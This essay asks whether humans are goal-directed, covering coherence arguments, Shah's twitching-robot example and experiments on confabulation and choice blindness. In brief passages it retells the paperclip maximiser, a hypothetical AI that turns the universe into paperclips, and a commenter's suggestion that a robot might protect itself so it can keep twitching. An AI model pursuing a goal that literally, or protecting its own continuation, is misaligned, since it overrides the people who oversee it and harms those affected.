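# Are humans goal-directed? Reasons made up after acting, and bodily goals such as eating and sleeping

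## What does it mean to ask whether people are goal-directed?

In the plainest sense, behaviour is goal-directed when it aims at something. When a person crosses the road to reach a shop, reaching the shop is the goal. People explain most of what they and others do in this way. Psychologists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have all asked whether such explanations describe what produces the behaviour or only make sense of it afterwards. There is some reason to doubt that they describe what produces it, since people in experiments have sincerely given reasons that did not produce what they did. But there is also some reason to think that people do pursue goals, since they keep eating, drinking and sleeping, and go to some trouble to do so, whatever they say about themselves.

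In 2019 two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, disagreed about whether people have goals. The sceptic argued that people see goals in things because they use their own minds as the model for everything else. Looked at in the right way, a bottle cap has a goal, keeping the drink in, which it achieves, while a person may have no goal at all. The sceptic wrote that they themselves just keep doing things, and can only afterwards construct a story in which they had been aiming at something. On this view, goals are part of how people describe the world, not part of the world itself.

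The other commenter, the respondent, thought this held people to a higher standard than bottle caps. The respondent argued that people keep their bodies in equilibrium by eating, sleeping, and doing more complicated things so that they can eat and sleep. This is more than a bottle cap does, and harder than what a thermostat does. As a rough test, the respondent suggested considering what someone would do in different circumstances. They would still pursue food and sleep, so a map of the world that left out their goals would be missing something.

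The exchange is slight, and neither side gives any evidence. But both may be right about what they noticed, since a person can be very bad at explaining why they opened the fridge and still reliably get enough to eat.

### Maximising something is not the same as having a goal

The two were commenting on a post by Ronny Fernandez, who had proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as pursuing a goal. Fernandez was answering Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah, who works on AI safety, was asking whether a very intelligent machine must have goals, but his argument applies to anything that behaves, including people.

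A coherence argument starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If they start with an apple, they will pay a penny to trade it for a cherry, another to trade the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back, which leaves them with the same apple and three pence less. Arguments of this kind support the conditions of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles satisfy those conditions, it chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, always picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale, called a utility function. This can seem to imply that anything clever enough to avoid such losses must have goals.

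Shah blocks that last step with a construction borrowed from earlier work. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far, and a for an action. Call the complete rule by which a system acts, for every possible h, its policy. Now define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps the system collects T points, the maximum possible, while a policy that differs from it at k of those steps collects T − k. So the system maximises U. We can construct a utility function that any other system maximises in the same way, because the construction works for any behaviour.

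Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches. In the discussion under the post, Shah accepted a version in which a random number generator drives the motors. The utility function U awards a point for each twitch at the exact time it happens, such as a left-arm jerk at noon and a right-leg jerk a second later. The robot gets a perfect score but isn't trying to do anything. An agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A also scores perfectly if U is built the same way. All behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour has no goal, so the fact that a system maximises a utility function doesn't show that it has a goal.

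One commenter still suspected that the robot wanted something, and suggested that it might try to protect itself because a broken robot cannot twitch. Shah answered that a robot trying to maximise its twitching might well do so but a random number generator will not, and that if the robot does break, the matching utility function is one that assigns 1 to its breaking at that exact moment. Another commenter considered a robot that makes the same twitch at every step, and proposed a utility function that looks more like a wish. In this function, a twitch at step t is worth 1/3^t and nothing else is worth anything. All the twitches after step t add up to half the value of the one at step t, so the robot never gains by skipping a twitch now to secure more of them later. The robot's behaviour fits a wish for twitches and a wish for one exact history of the universe equally well, though these are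 different wishes.

That result is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer goals directly from behaviour. Someone writes U after the behaviour, it fits whatever happened, and it can't be used to predict anything. This makes U a pure case of the after-the-fact story that the sceptic describes.

Requiring people's preferences to be consistent does not rule out any behavior if those preferences can be about whole histories. The fruit trader may have wanted to make that exact round of trades. Grace (2021), who disagrees with Shah on the larger issue, points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that travellers routinely pay to get to Paris and then pay again to get home, without being cheated by the airline.

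Critics of Shah's post have replied that the behavior of real creatures is not drawn at random from all possible policies. Animals that ran in circles would waste energy and lose out to those that did not, which would explain why living things mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. This seems right for people, but it is consistent with Shah's point, because the evidence for goals then comes from biology and not from the logic of consistent choice.

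In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the preceding post of the series, Shah suggests that a real goal, unlike U, lets an observer predict what a system will do in circumstances it has not met before. Two programs might play noughts and crosses identically, one by searching ahead through the rules for the best move and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses easily. Only the searching program ever seemed to be trying to win. Shah counts many people as goal-directed in this sense, even though their brains contain no ready-made goal for them to consult. But Shah acknowledges having no theory that separates proper goals from contrived ones such as "choose actions that start with A", so the distinction relies heavily on intuition.

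### Goals, functions, habits and bodily balance

A goal is a state of affairs that behaviour is directed at, such as being on the 8.10 train. Accounts differ on whether the system must represent that state internally. A function is what a thing is for, and it can come from a designer, a user or natural selection. A doorstop has the function of holding a door open, but it has no goal. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay from the same forum, imagines a robot whose program finds anything that looks blue and shoots it with a laser. Perhaps the US Department of Homeland Security wanted it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. On the essay's account, that goal belonged to the department, and the robot only carries out a behaviour, without even the more modest goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world.

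In the broad sense, "goal-directed" describes behaviour that tends to reach the same end state from different starting points and despite disturbances. For example, a commuter who finds the bridge closed takes the ring road and still gets to work. Psychologists often use a narrower sense, in which an agent chooses an action because they expect it to lead to a certain outcome and currently want that outcome. For example, someone goes to the fridge because they want milk and believe there is some in it, and they wouldn't go if they learned the milk was sour.

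A habit lacks that sensitivity. A familiar cue triggers it whatever the outcome is currently worth, as when people flick the light switch on entering a room during a power cut. Homeostasis means keeping a bodily variable, such as temperature or body water, within a range by counteracting departures from it. Sweating on a hot day, for example, fits the broad definition of goal-directed behaviour rather well but does not fit the narrow one, since nobody sweats because they expect to cool down.

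### Six cases and a shifting standard

Making an outcome more likely is neither sufficient nor necessary for pursuing it as a goal. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* introduced the bottle cap as a counterexample to a kind of definition stated in a later post of Filan's, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. On this definition, a system optimises for a goal if and only if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had its parts scrambled at random. Water would spill without the cap, so the cap would count as an optimiser, which Filan regards as absurd. The definition also leaves out some systems that do pursue goals. To show this, Filan adapts a type of thought experiment, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that is used against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.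 For example, suppose a man goes out for milk, but his flatmate would have fetched it if he weren't there. The man is trying to get milk, even though his going makes no difference to whether it arrives.

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point, the temperature it acts to restore, and turns the heating or cooling on or off to reach it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats this as the simplest way of generating actions, but denies the thermostat "functional agency" because it cannot adapt when the link between its actions and their outcomes changes. If someone wired the heater and the cooler the wrong way round, the thermostat would drive the room steadily further from the set point.

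The paper's definition requires independence in choosing means, but not in choosing ends, and hunger fits this. People don't choose to be hungry, but they do choose between cooking and walking to the shop, and they try something else if the shop is shut. *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* describes the body's part in this: a hormone from the empty stomach excites certain neurons, signals from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them, and they probably act on the systems that make eating seem good. Sleep is a harder case, because someone who goes to bed early may be pursuing sleep, but once asleep they aren't choosing anything.

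The paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in his book *Superintelligence*, is an extreme example of goal-directedness. In the version retold in *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a paperclip factory gives a superintelligent machine the final goal of maximising paperclips, and the machine pursues this goal literally, turning the entire universe into paperclips.

| Case | Serves a maker's purpose? | Knows its aim? | Reliably brings about an end? |
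|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | Only while little disturbs it |
| Twitching robot | Only if someone built it to twitch | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, while the wiring is right |
| Hungry person | Has no maker | Usually | Yes, by varying the means |
| Sleeping person | Has no maker | Not while asleep | Open to dispute |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes, to the letter | Depends on its design | Yes |

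The sceptic switches between these columns. The sceptic judged the bottle cap and the twitching robot by function. The cap qualified because someone made it to keep liquid in, and the robot qualified on the assumption that the sceptic had built it to twitch. For the next two cases, the sceptic looked at self-knowledge. The paperclip maximiser might not qualify because it has no idea that it is making paperclips, and the sceptic might not qualify because the aim only appeared afterwards. When the sceptic remarked that the cap keeps doing a fine job, the standard was performance, meaning how reliably an end comes about.

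Whether something counts as goal-directed depends on the standard used. If the standard is serving a maker's purpose, both the cap and the paperclip maximiser pass, since somebody programmed the maximiser to make paperclips. If it is knowing one's aim, the cap fails and people pass at least some of the time. If it is performance, the hungry person does well, the maximiser does extremely well and the random twitcher fails. The respondent also objected that a machine that makes paperclips only because its program tells it to is not maximising anything, since optimising means choosing from a range of possibilities.

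When the respondent objected that the sceptic was using "goal-directed" in several ways, the sceptic agreed and took it as support, arguing that what counts as a goal depends on which feature of a thing the speaker finds important. That seems a fair description of how people talk, but it does not follow that there are no goals. What counts as "tall" also depends on the speaker's purposes, yet once somebody defines it as "over two metres", anyone can measure whether a thing is tall.

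### Three questions in one

Even with a fixed standard, the dispute conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether goals cause behaviour, whether people know their goals, and whether goals exist apart from an observer's description.

A common view in philosophy is that we explain an action by citing a want and a belief that helped cause it. For example, a man turned the key because he wanted the engine running and believed that the key would start it. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on agency in AI systems, similarly defines agency as the capacity for actions that are intentional, rational, explainable and caused by the agent's mental states. But behaviour can move towards an outcome without being caused by a want for that outcome. Someone nervous at a party might pick the label off a bottle. Each bit of picking brings the bottle closer to being bare, but the person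 might not be at all disappointed if a waiter took it away, and nerves may explain the picking better than a wish for a bare bottle does.

*Active Inference* also ties causes closely to explanations, since a model of the world that links an agent's mental states to its actions is supposed to guarantee that the actions are explainable. The tie looks looser in people. In *Making sense*, Parks-Stamm, Oettingen and Gollwitzer study how people explain goal-directed behaviour when they are unaware of its cause. They build on earlier findings, one of which suggests that briefcases and other business items can trigger a goal of competing in a negotiation without the negotiator intending it. Whether or not every such effect holds up, it is coherent to say that the negotiator has a goal that drives the bargaining and that they could not name if asked.

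The mismatch can also go the other way. *Urges vs. Goals* defines goals as the things people tell themselves they are aiming at, such as exercising three times a week, and observes that these can differ wildly from what people actually do. Under this definition, everybody knows their goals, and the open question is whether those goals affect behaviour. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* explores a possibility in between, that people read goals into their past behaviour and then actually adopt them. A goal adopted this way may help explain later acts even though it came too late to explain the original one.

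The most philosophical of the three questions is whether goals exist apart from a description, and the sceptic's talk of map and territory was an answer to it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends a similar but more careful answer. It argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, which is a set of commitments that are to some extent arbitrary. One of them is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Another is which variables to include in a causal model, since one plausible choice can reveal an agent where another reveals none. In the case of the hungry person, hunger might count as something the person does to stay fed if we draw the boundary around the whole body, but as a pressure from outside if we draw it around the deliberating mind.

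Still, speed also depends on a reference frame, and once someone has picked the platform as the frame, a train's speed is a matter of fact. Depending on a frame would make goals relative, but the sceptic has to show that they are invented.

Filan takes the contrary view, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. An example from Grace gives this some support. Two couples are sitting in two parked cars. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other couple are deadlocked, because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars' behaviour looks the same from outside, but the difference inside will probably show when the second couple settle the matter and drive off. If single creatures are like the cars, a description of their goals can be right or wrong about more than their movements so far. Grace grants that it is not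 obvious which inner parts of a creature should be called "preferences".

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* leaves open two readings of the claim that something is goal-directed. The claim may reflect our ignorance, as when people explained wind and rain by the moods of gods because they had no better model. Or it may be about the thing itself, and mean that assuming a goal lets us predict precisely how it will behave in new situations. With people, unlike gods, we can check by changing the circumstances, or making the supposed goal worthless, and seeing what they do.

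The sceptic observes that people make up reasons after acting, which bears on whether they know their goals. To conclude from this that people have no goals, the sceptic must also assume that an aim nobody had in mind at the time cannot have steered the action. Eating and sleeping look like counterexamples to that assumption, provided that they are goals people pursue and not merely functions their bodies perform.

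## How well do people know why they acted?

Psychologists have been collecting evidence since the 1970s that people make up reasons after they act, though the sceptic on LessWrong gave none. It is hard to show that a reason is false. If a man says he left a party early because he was tired, nobody can check directly. Experimenters usually get round this by introducing a cause themselves, such as the order in which they lay things out. They confirm that it affects what people do, then ask people for their reasons and see whether they mention it.

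### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everybody denied it.

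The two psychologists had tried to influence people with the smell of the clothes, but it didn't work. The preference for items on the right also appeared among 378 people comparing four different nightgowns. The cause is uncertain, but shoppers may put off deciding until they have seen everything, which would favour whatever they look at last.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

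People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it were asked to predict its effect, and their answers followed almost exactly the same pattern.

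If people who never read the passage give the same answer as people who did, the readers may be guessing too. The two psychologists propose that someone who has to explain a response relies on a theory about what usually causes such responses (sad details make a story sadder, for instance) rather than a memory of what went on in their head. On this account, people are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, because their theory then happens to fit, and wrong otherwise.

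Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports. They also granted that shoppers might have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. And the cause the experimenters introduced might have been only one of several, so people might sometimes have been right to name another as more important.

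The detergent study shows how this could happen. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the cue and 20% say it with the cue, about half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" could be true. The cue's effect shows up only in a comparison of the two groups, which no student could make. Likewise, some people who picked the right-hand pair of stockings would have picked that pair wherever it lay.

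*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection, that sceptics have been testing the wrong thing. It argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not what caused that process to go one way, and that sceptics also mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. A shopper might know that they felt each pair and then settled on the last, without knowing that its place in the row had made them more likely to choose it.

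This objection may defend introspection, but it does little for people's explanations of their choices. When we ask someone why they picked a pair of stockings, we usually want to know what made the difference, and the shoppers couldn't say. Still, the objection limits what the experiment shows. The shoppers were wrong about what led them to choose a particular pair, but nothing in the experiment suggests they were wrong about their aim, which was to find the best pair, as the interviewer had asked. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

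### Explanations from a divided brain

Some striking examples of made-up reasons come from a few people with epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. When a picture flashes briefly on the left, it therefore reaches the right hemisphere of these "split-brain" patients, but not the hemisphere that controls speech.

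The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe one such patient, a teenager known as P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked P.S. to choose related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but when they asked him why he had chosen these pictures, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

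Patients gave similar explanations when they followed commands. When only a patient's right hemisphere saw the word "walk", he might get up and, when asked where he was going, say he was going to get a drink. Gazzaniga called the left-hemisphere system that produces these explanations "the interpreter" and proposed that everyone has one.

These answers are hard to explain as attempts to save face. P.S. could have said he didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel, but he promptly gave a reason that fitted all the information available to his left hemisphere. So a person can give a quick, sincere and sensible explanation without any access to the real cause.

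P.S.'s case is much weaker evidence about everybody else. There were very few split-brain patients, and their severe epilepsy may have changed how their brains developed. More importantly, the operation had cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached his speech system, so we can infer little from his wrong explanation about how often people are wrong when that route is intact. The split-brain cases show that people can explain an act without knowing its cause, but we need to study people who haven't had the operation to find out whether this ordinarily happens.

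### Reasons for choices nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people with intact brains to explain choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but for three of the pairs used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014).

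On most of the other swaps, people explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might say, holding the photograph of a blonde, that he preferred blondes. That can't be why he made his choice, because the woman he picked had dark hair. Johansson and Hall named the effect "choice blindness". In interviews afterwards, 84% of people said they would have noticed such a swap. Later experiments got similar results with the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

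A study by Sagana and colleagues suggests that forgetting does not explain why people miss changes to their choices. In the study, 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a scale from 1 to 10. The computer then showed the ratings again and asked for reasons for ten of them, three of which it had shifted by three points. People objected to about 41% of the shifted ratings. Later the experimenters said that some ratings had been altered and asked people to recall the originals. People recalled the exact original for 46% of the altered ratings, no worse than for the unaltered ones, and gave the false rating for only about 3%. Those who had missed a change remembered their original rating about as well as those who had caught it.

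The researchers acknowledge that people may have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering their original ratings. People's recollections also drifted slightly towards the false ratings. But most of the original judgement seems to have survived, even when people had just defended a different one. Either they had the right answer available and didn't compare it with what was on the screen, or they compared the two and said nothing.

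### Did people really miss the swaps?

People who notice a swap often don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, point out that earlier experiments mostly counted a swap as undetected if the person didn't complain, and that nobody had encouraged them to. They ran two computer experiments to find out what people had noticed.

In one experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On some trials, a single photograph then appeared for five seconds while the person explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of the 30 trials, the photograph shown was the one they had rejected. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers told people that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to mark the swapped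 pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs. Another 23 people did a similar task with black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps reported then or afterwards | 92% | 72% |
| Swaps never reported | 7% | 26% |
| Share of swaps not reported at the time that people marked afterwards | 83% | 29% |

(Ambiguous remarks account for the few swaps missing from the table.)

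Ten of the people looking at colour photographs never mentioned a swap while the experiment was running, but afterwards they correctly marked an average of 6.7 of the eight swapped pairs. People in this experiment wrongly marked fewer than one unswapped pair each, so the ten weren't marking pairs at random. Nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. One person was audibly surprised by the first two swaps, then gave reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. People who reported some swaps but not others often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake.

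The pupil measurements fit this account fairly well. On average, people's pupils widened more after swaps they did not report at the time than after unswapped pictures, and about as much as after swaps they did report. But for swaps that people reported neither at the time nor afterwards, the widening was clear only with faces. The colour photographs produced only 16 such trials with usable recordings, too few to draw a conclusion.

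Pupil size can't show what somebody was aware of, either. An earlier eye-tracking study by Philip Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, and took them as a sign of mental effort in people who were unaware of the change. Grassi and colleagues think awareness is more likely, because nearly everybody in their experiments said afterwards that they had noticed swaps. This is persuasive for colour photographs, where people could also say which swaps they had noticed, but less so for faces. People marked only 29% of the face swaps they had let pass, and it is easy to say "yes, I noticed" after a researcher has revealed the trick.

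The new results show that we can't assume people missed a swap just because they didn't report it. Across both experiments, people later identified about two thirds of the swaps that they hadn't reported at the time. Eight of the ten silent participants said that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Confabulation means sincerely giving a false explanation, so if they knew that the picture wasn't their choice, they were playing along rather than confabulating. The same may be true of many explanations in older experiments, where participants had an extra reason to stay silent because they were face to face with the experimenter who had just handed them the wrong photograph.

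The results don't show that people notice every swap. Grassi and colleagues write that their results suggest "no failure of detection", which is hard to reconcile with the 26% of face swaps that people never reported. The memory test could also overstate what people noticed. Someone who sees a pair again, remembers which picture came up and knows which one they prefer can work out that there was a swap, even if they didn't notice it at the time. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inference could have influenced the results.

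They also did not repeat the original card trick. The trick could fool people more thoroughly than a computer does, because someone holding a photograph they have just watched an experimenter pick up has good reason to believe it is the one they chose. Missing the swap would be a fairly reasonable mistake. High rates of blindness are still found, and in a 2026 study by Wu, 91% of swapped judgments went undetected.

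So choice blindness probably happens, but less often than the 13% figure suggests. It is also only indirect evidence about ordinary explanations. When Johansson and Hall compared what people said about swapped and unswapped faces, the explanations were much alike, which raises the possibility that people made up both kinds on the spot. But a true explanation can sound the same as an invented one, so someone who says "I liked her smile" about the face they actually chose may be right.

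### Weighing up homes and films

To check whether people are right about how they made their real choices, researchers have to work it out without asking them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this by collecting many choices from each person. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes, which were described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, they rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said which of several strategies they had used.

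The fitting starts from a simple model in which people score each option and tend to pick the higher score. An option's score is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x says how the option does on one attribute, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. A negative weight means that the person would rather have less of something, such as traffic. Since people aren't perfectly consistent, the model turns the difference in scores into a probability:

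P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here β measures how reliably the person follows the scores. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they nearly always take the higher-scoring option.

Suppose for simplicity that only two attributes matter. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. Someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen would score A at 0.715 and B at 0.48. If β is 4, they would choose A about 72% of the time. If the two weights were swapped, they would choose A only about 15% of the time. So choosing A is evidence for the first set of weights. One choice is weak evidence, but the fitting program calculates how probable all 100 choices would be under different weights and values of β, and finds the weights that best account for them.

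Not everyone chooses this carefully, so Morris and colleagues also fitted five simpler methods. Some people decide based on one attribute alone. Others count several attributes equally and ignore the rest. A third shortcut is to note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much, and people can use it alone or with either of the other two. For each of these methods and the full calculation, the program estimates how likely it is that the person used it. It lowers this estimate for methods flexible enough to fit almost any set of choices. It then averages the weights from all six methods, giving more influence to the more likely ones.

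The fitting produced nine weights for each person, which the researchers compared with the nine weights that the person reported. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment with homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 with films. The researchers also tested the fitting method on simulated choosers whose weights they already knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

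Some of this success was easy, because about half the people in the experiments with homes relied on a single attribute and only had to say which one it was. Without these people, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People also did reasonably well at naming their method. Between 35% and 47% got it entirely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Decision scientists did not expect these results. When Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32. Researchers seem to have adopted Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism more widely than the pair's evidence justified, at least for choices of this kind.

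### Introspecting or just watching?

People can report their reasons accurately without looking inward. Someone who notices that they keep picking the bigger home could conclude that size matters to them, just as they would about a friend who did the same. They could also rely on the common knowledge that people like big homes. Nisbett and Wilson would count either as theorising about oneself, with no special access to the process behind the choice.

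Morris and colleagues tested this by recruiting observers. Each observer saw the same tables as one earlier participant and the option that participant had picked from each, then answered the same questions about that participant. Observers therefore had the same outward evidence as the participants and, on average, the same common knowledge. If people learn their own weights only from these, observers should be as accurate as the participants. To make sure the observers tried, the researchers paid them for accuracy, which they hadn't done for the participants.

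The choosers still did better than the observers, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Their reported weights accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes, and about five times as much for films. They were also better at saying which method they had used. In the *Rabbit, Run* study, by contrast, people who had never read the passage gave the same answers as those who had.

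The comparison can't fully separate introspection from other private knowledge. A chooser might know that they once hated living in a tiny flat, and infer that size must have mattered. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate about their weights, and observers did no better when they were closer to the chooser in age and other demographics. Neither check rules out private memories altogether. Observers also did fairly well, so some of what choosers know about themselves could come from watching their own behaviour.

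Whatever the source, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. People's questionnaire ratings of their own self-insight did not predict how accurate they were.

### Schools and lotteries

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from another study of how people weigh attributes, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. They had people make 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools that differed in attributes such as graduation rate, test results and parents' ratings. The participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.52 in a mixed group and 0.54 in a group of parents with children of high-school age. It was slightly lower in two further experiments. Choosing strictly by the stated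 weights would have led to a different school in 16% to 21% of decisions.

Cash and Oppenheimer didn't expect a perfect 1, because 14 choices are too few to estimate anyone's weights exactly. They simulated people who always followed their stated weights, and even these averaged only 0.69 to 0.79. Real people scored well below that. The researchers conclude that parents often don't know what drives their choice of school, which is a problem for policies that rely on parents to pick the right one.

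The correlations of 0.54 for schools and 0.86 for homes measure different things, so they don't show that people understand their taste in housing better than their taste in schools. The one for homes measures how closely each person's nine reported weights matched that person's nine fitted weights. For schools, the researchers took one attribute at a time and checked whether the people who said they cared most about it were the ones who did. Suppose everybody gives graduation rate a weight of about 30% and class trips about 2%, and says so. Each person's account would be excellent, but because people would differ so little, small errors could push the correlation for graduation rate towards zero.

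The school study also had far fewer choices per person than the study by Morris and colleagues, and it assumed that everybody adds up weighted attributes, while Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants chose that way. The simulated parents followed their weights without error, which no real parent would do, so the ceiling of 0.79 may be a little too high. These points don't remove the gap, and the finding that 16% to 21% of choices changed is useful because it doesn't depend on correlations. It also means that in about four out of five decisions, the stated and fitted weights led to the same school.

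Both studies gave people a list of attributes to rate. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) instead let people explain their choices in their own words. The 86 participants chose between two lotteries at a time, such as a small chance of €6,000 and twice that chance of €3,000. After each of 20 choices, they wrote a few lines about how and why they had made it. The researchers had listed 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the better worst outcome, each with a formal rule for which lottery it favours. A language model then identified which of these reasons appeared in each explanation. In 95% of cases, the reasons it identified favoured the lottery the person had picked.

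This agreement between reasons and choices is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because people wrote their reasons after choosing, and a reason invented to justify a choice will also favour it. Somebody who defends a face they never picked, for example, gives reasons that fit the face they are holding. We could separate real reasons from rationalisations only if the reasons gave us information that the choice didn't.

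Fuławka and colleagues tried this by using the reasons people gave for some choices to predict other choices. They compared these predictions with ones based on every reason that fitted the choices, whether or not anybody had mentioned it. The predictions from written reasons were as accurate or slightly more accurate, by up to 3.5 percentage points, while using a much narrower set of reasons. People's accounts therefore seemed to leave out some reasons that fitted only by coincidence. This is modest evidence that the accounts contain real information about how people chose, though the researchers accept that people partly reconstruct a choice when they explain it afterwards.

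### When self-reports can be trusted

The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies put people in very different situations. People identified the reasons for their choices well when the options clearly differed and they chose using information in front of them, and badly when the options were alike or the real influence was something they had no reason to consider.

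Whether people know what they chose depends partly on how different the options are. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment with faces, people were less likely to report a swap when the two faces were similarly attractive, and more likely to report one when they had been confident in their choice. This makes sense, because someone who barely preferred one face has little to remember or defend, and may be happy to change their mind. The stockings are the extreme case, since all four pairs were identical and any shopper who gave quality as a reason was bound to be wrong. It would be unfair to judge how well people explain their choice of career, say, by how well they explain a choice like that.

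The evidence is mixed on whether people know more about choices that matter to them. In earlier work that Grassi and colleagues review, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps, and adults were better at spotting altered answers on subjects they felt strongly about. But the chance of winning a voucher made no difference in the experiment with colour photographs, where people were already well motivated. Parents of teenagers presumably care a good deal about schools, yet they knew their own weights no better than the mixed group did. Caring about a choice may help people remember what they chose without giving them more insight into how they weighed it up.

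How well people know why they acted probably depends most on whether the real cause was noticeable. The tables of homes and films listed everything that the experimenters varied systematically, so people only had to say how much each thing had counted, not discover an influence they had never thought of, such as which home was on the left. Morris and colleagues suspect that people may be less aware of how attributes affect them when these aren't laid out so plainly.

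To identify a cause correctly, people also have to find it believable. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants knew the others were there but denied that this had affected them, however the experimenters put the question. People can also blame a noticeable, believable influence that had no effect. When students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, the noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them.

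Time matters too, but asking people right away doesn't help if they never noticed the cause. The students who named a detergent gave their reasons immediately and still left out the word pairs. Delay mainly weakens people's memory of what they chose or thought in the first place, and studies of choice blindness suggest that people miss swaps more easily when they come a day or more after the choice. In a study by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, also described by Nisbett and Wilson, people wrote essays against their own opinions and, as often happens, came to agree somewhat with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

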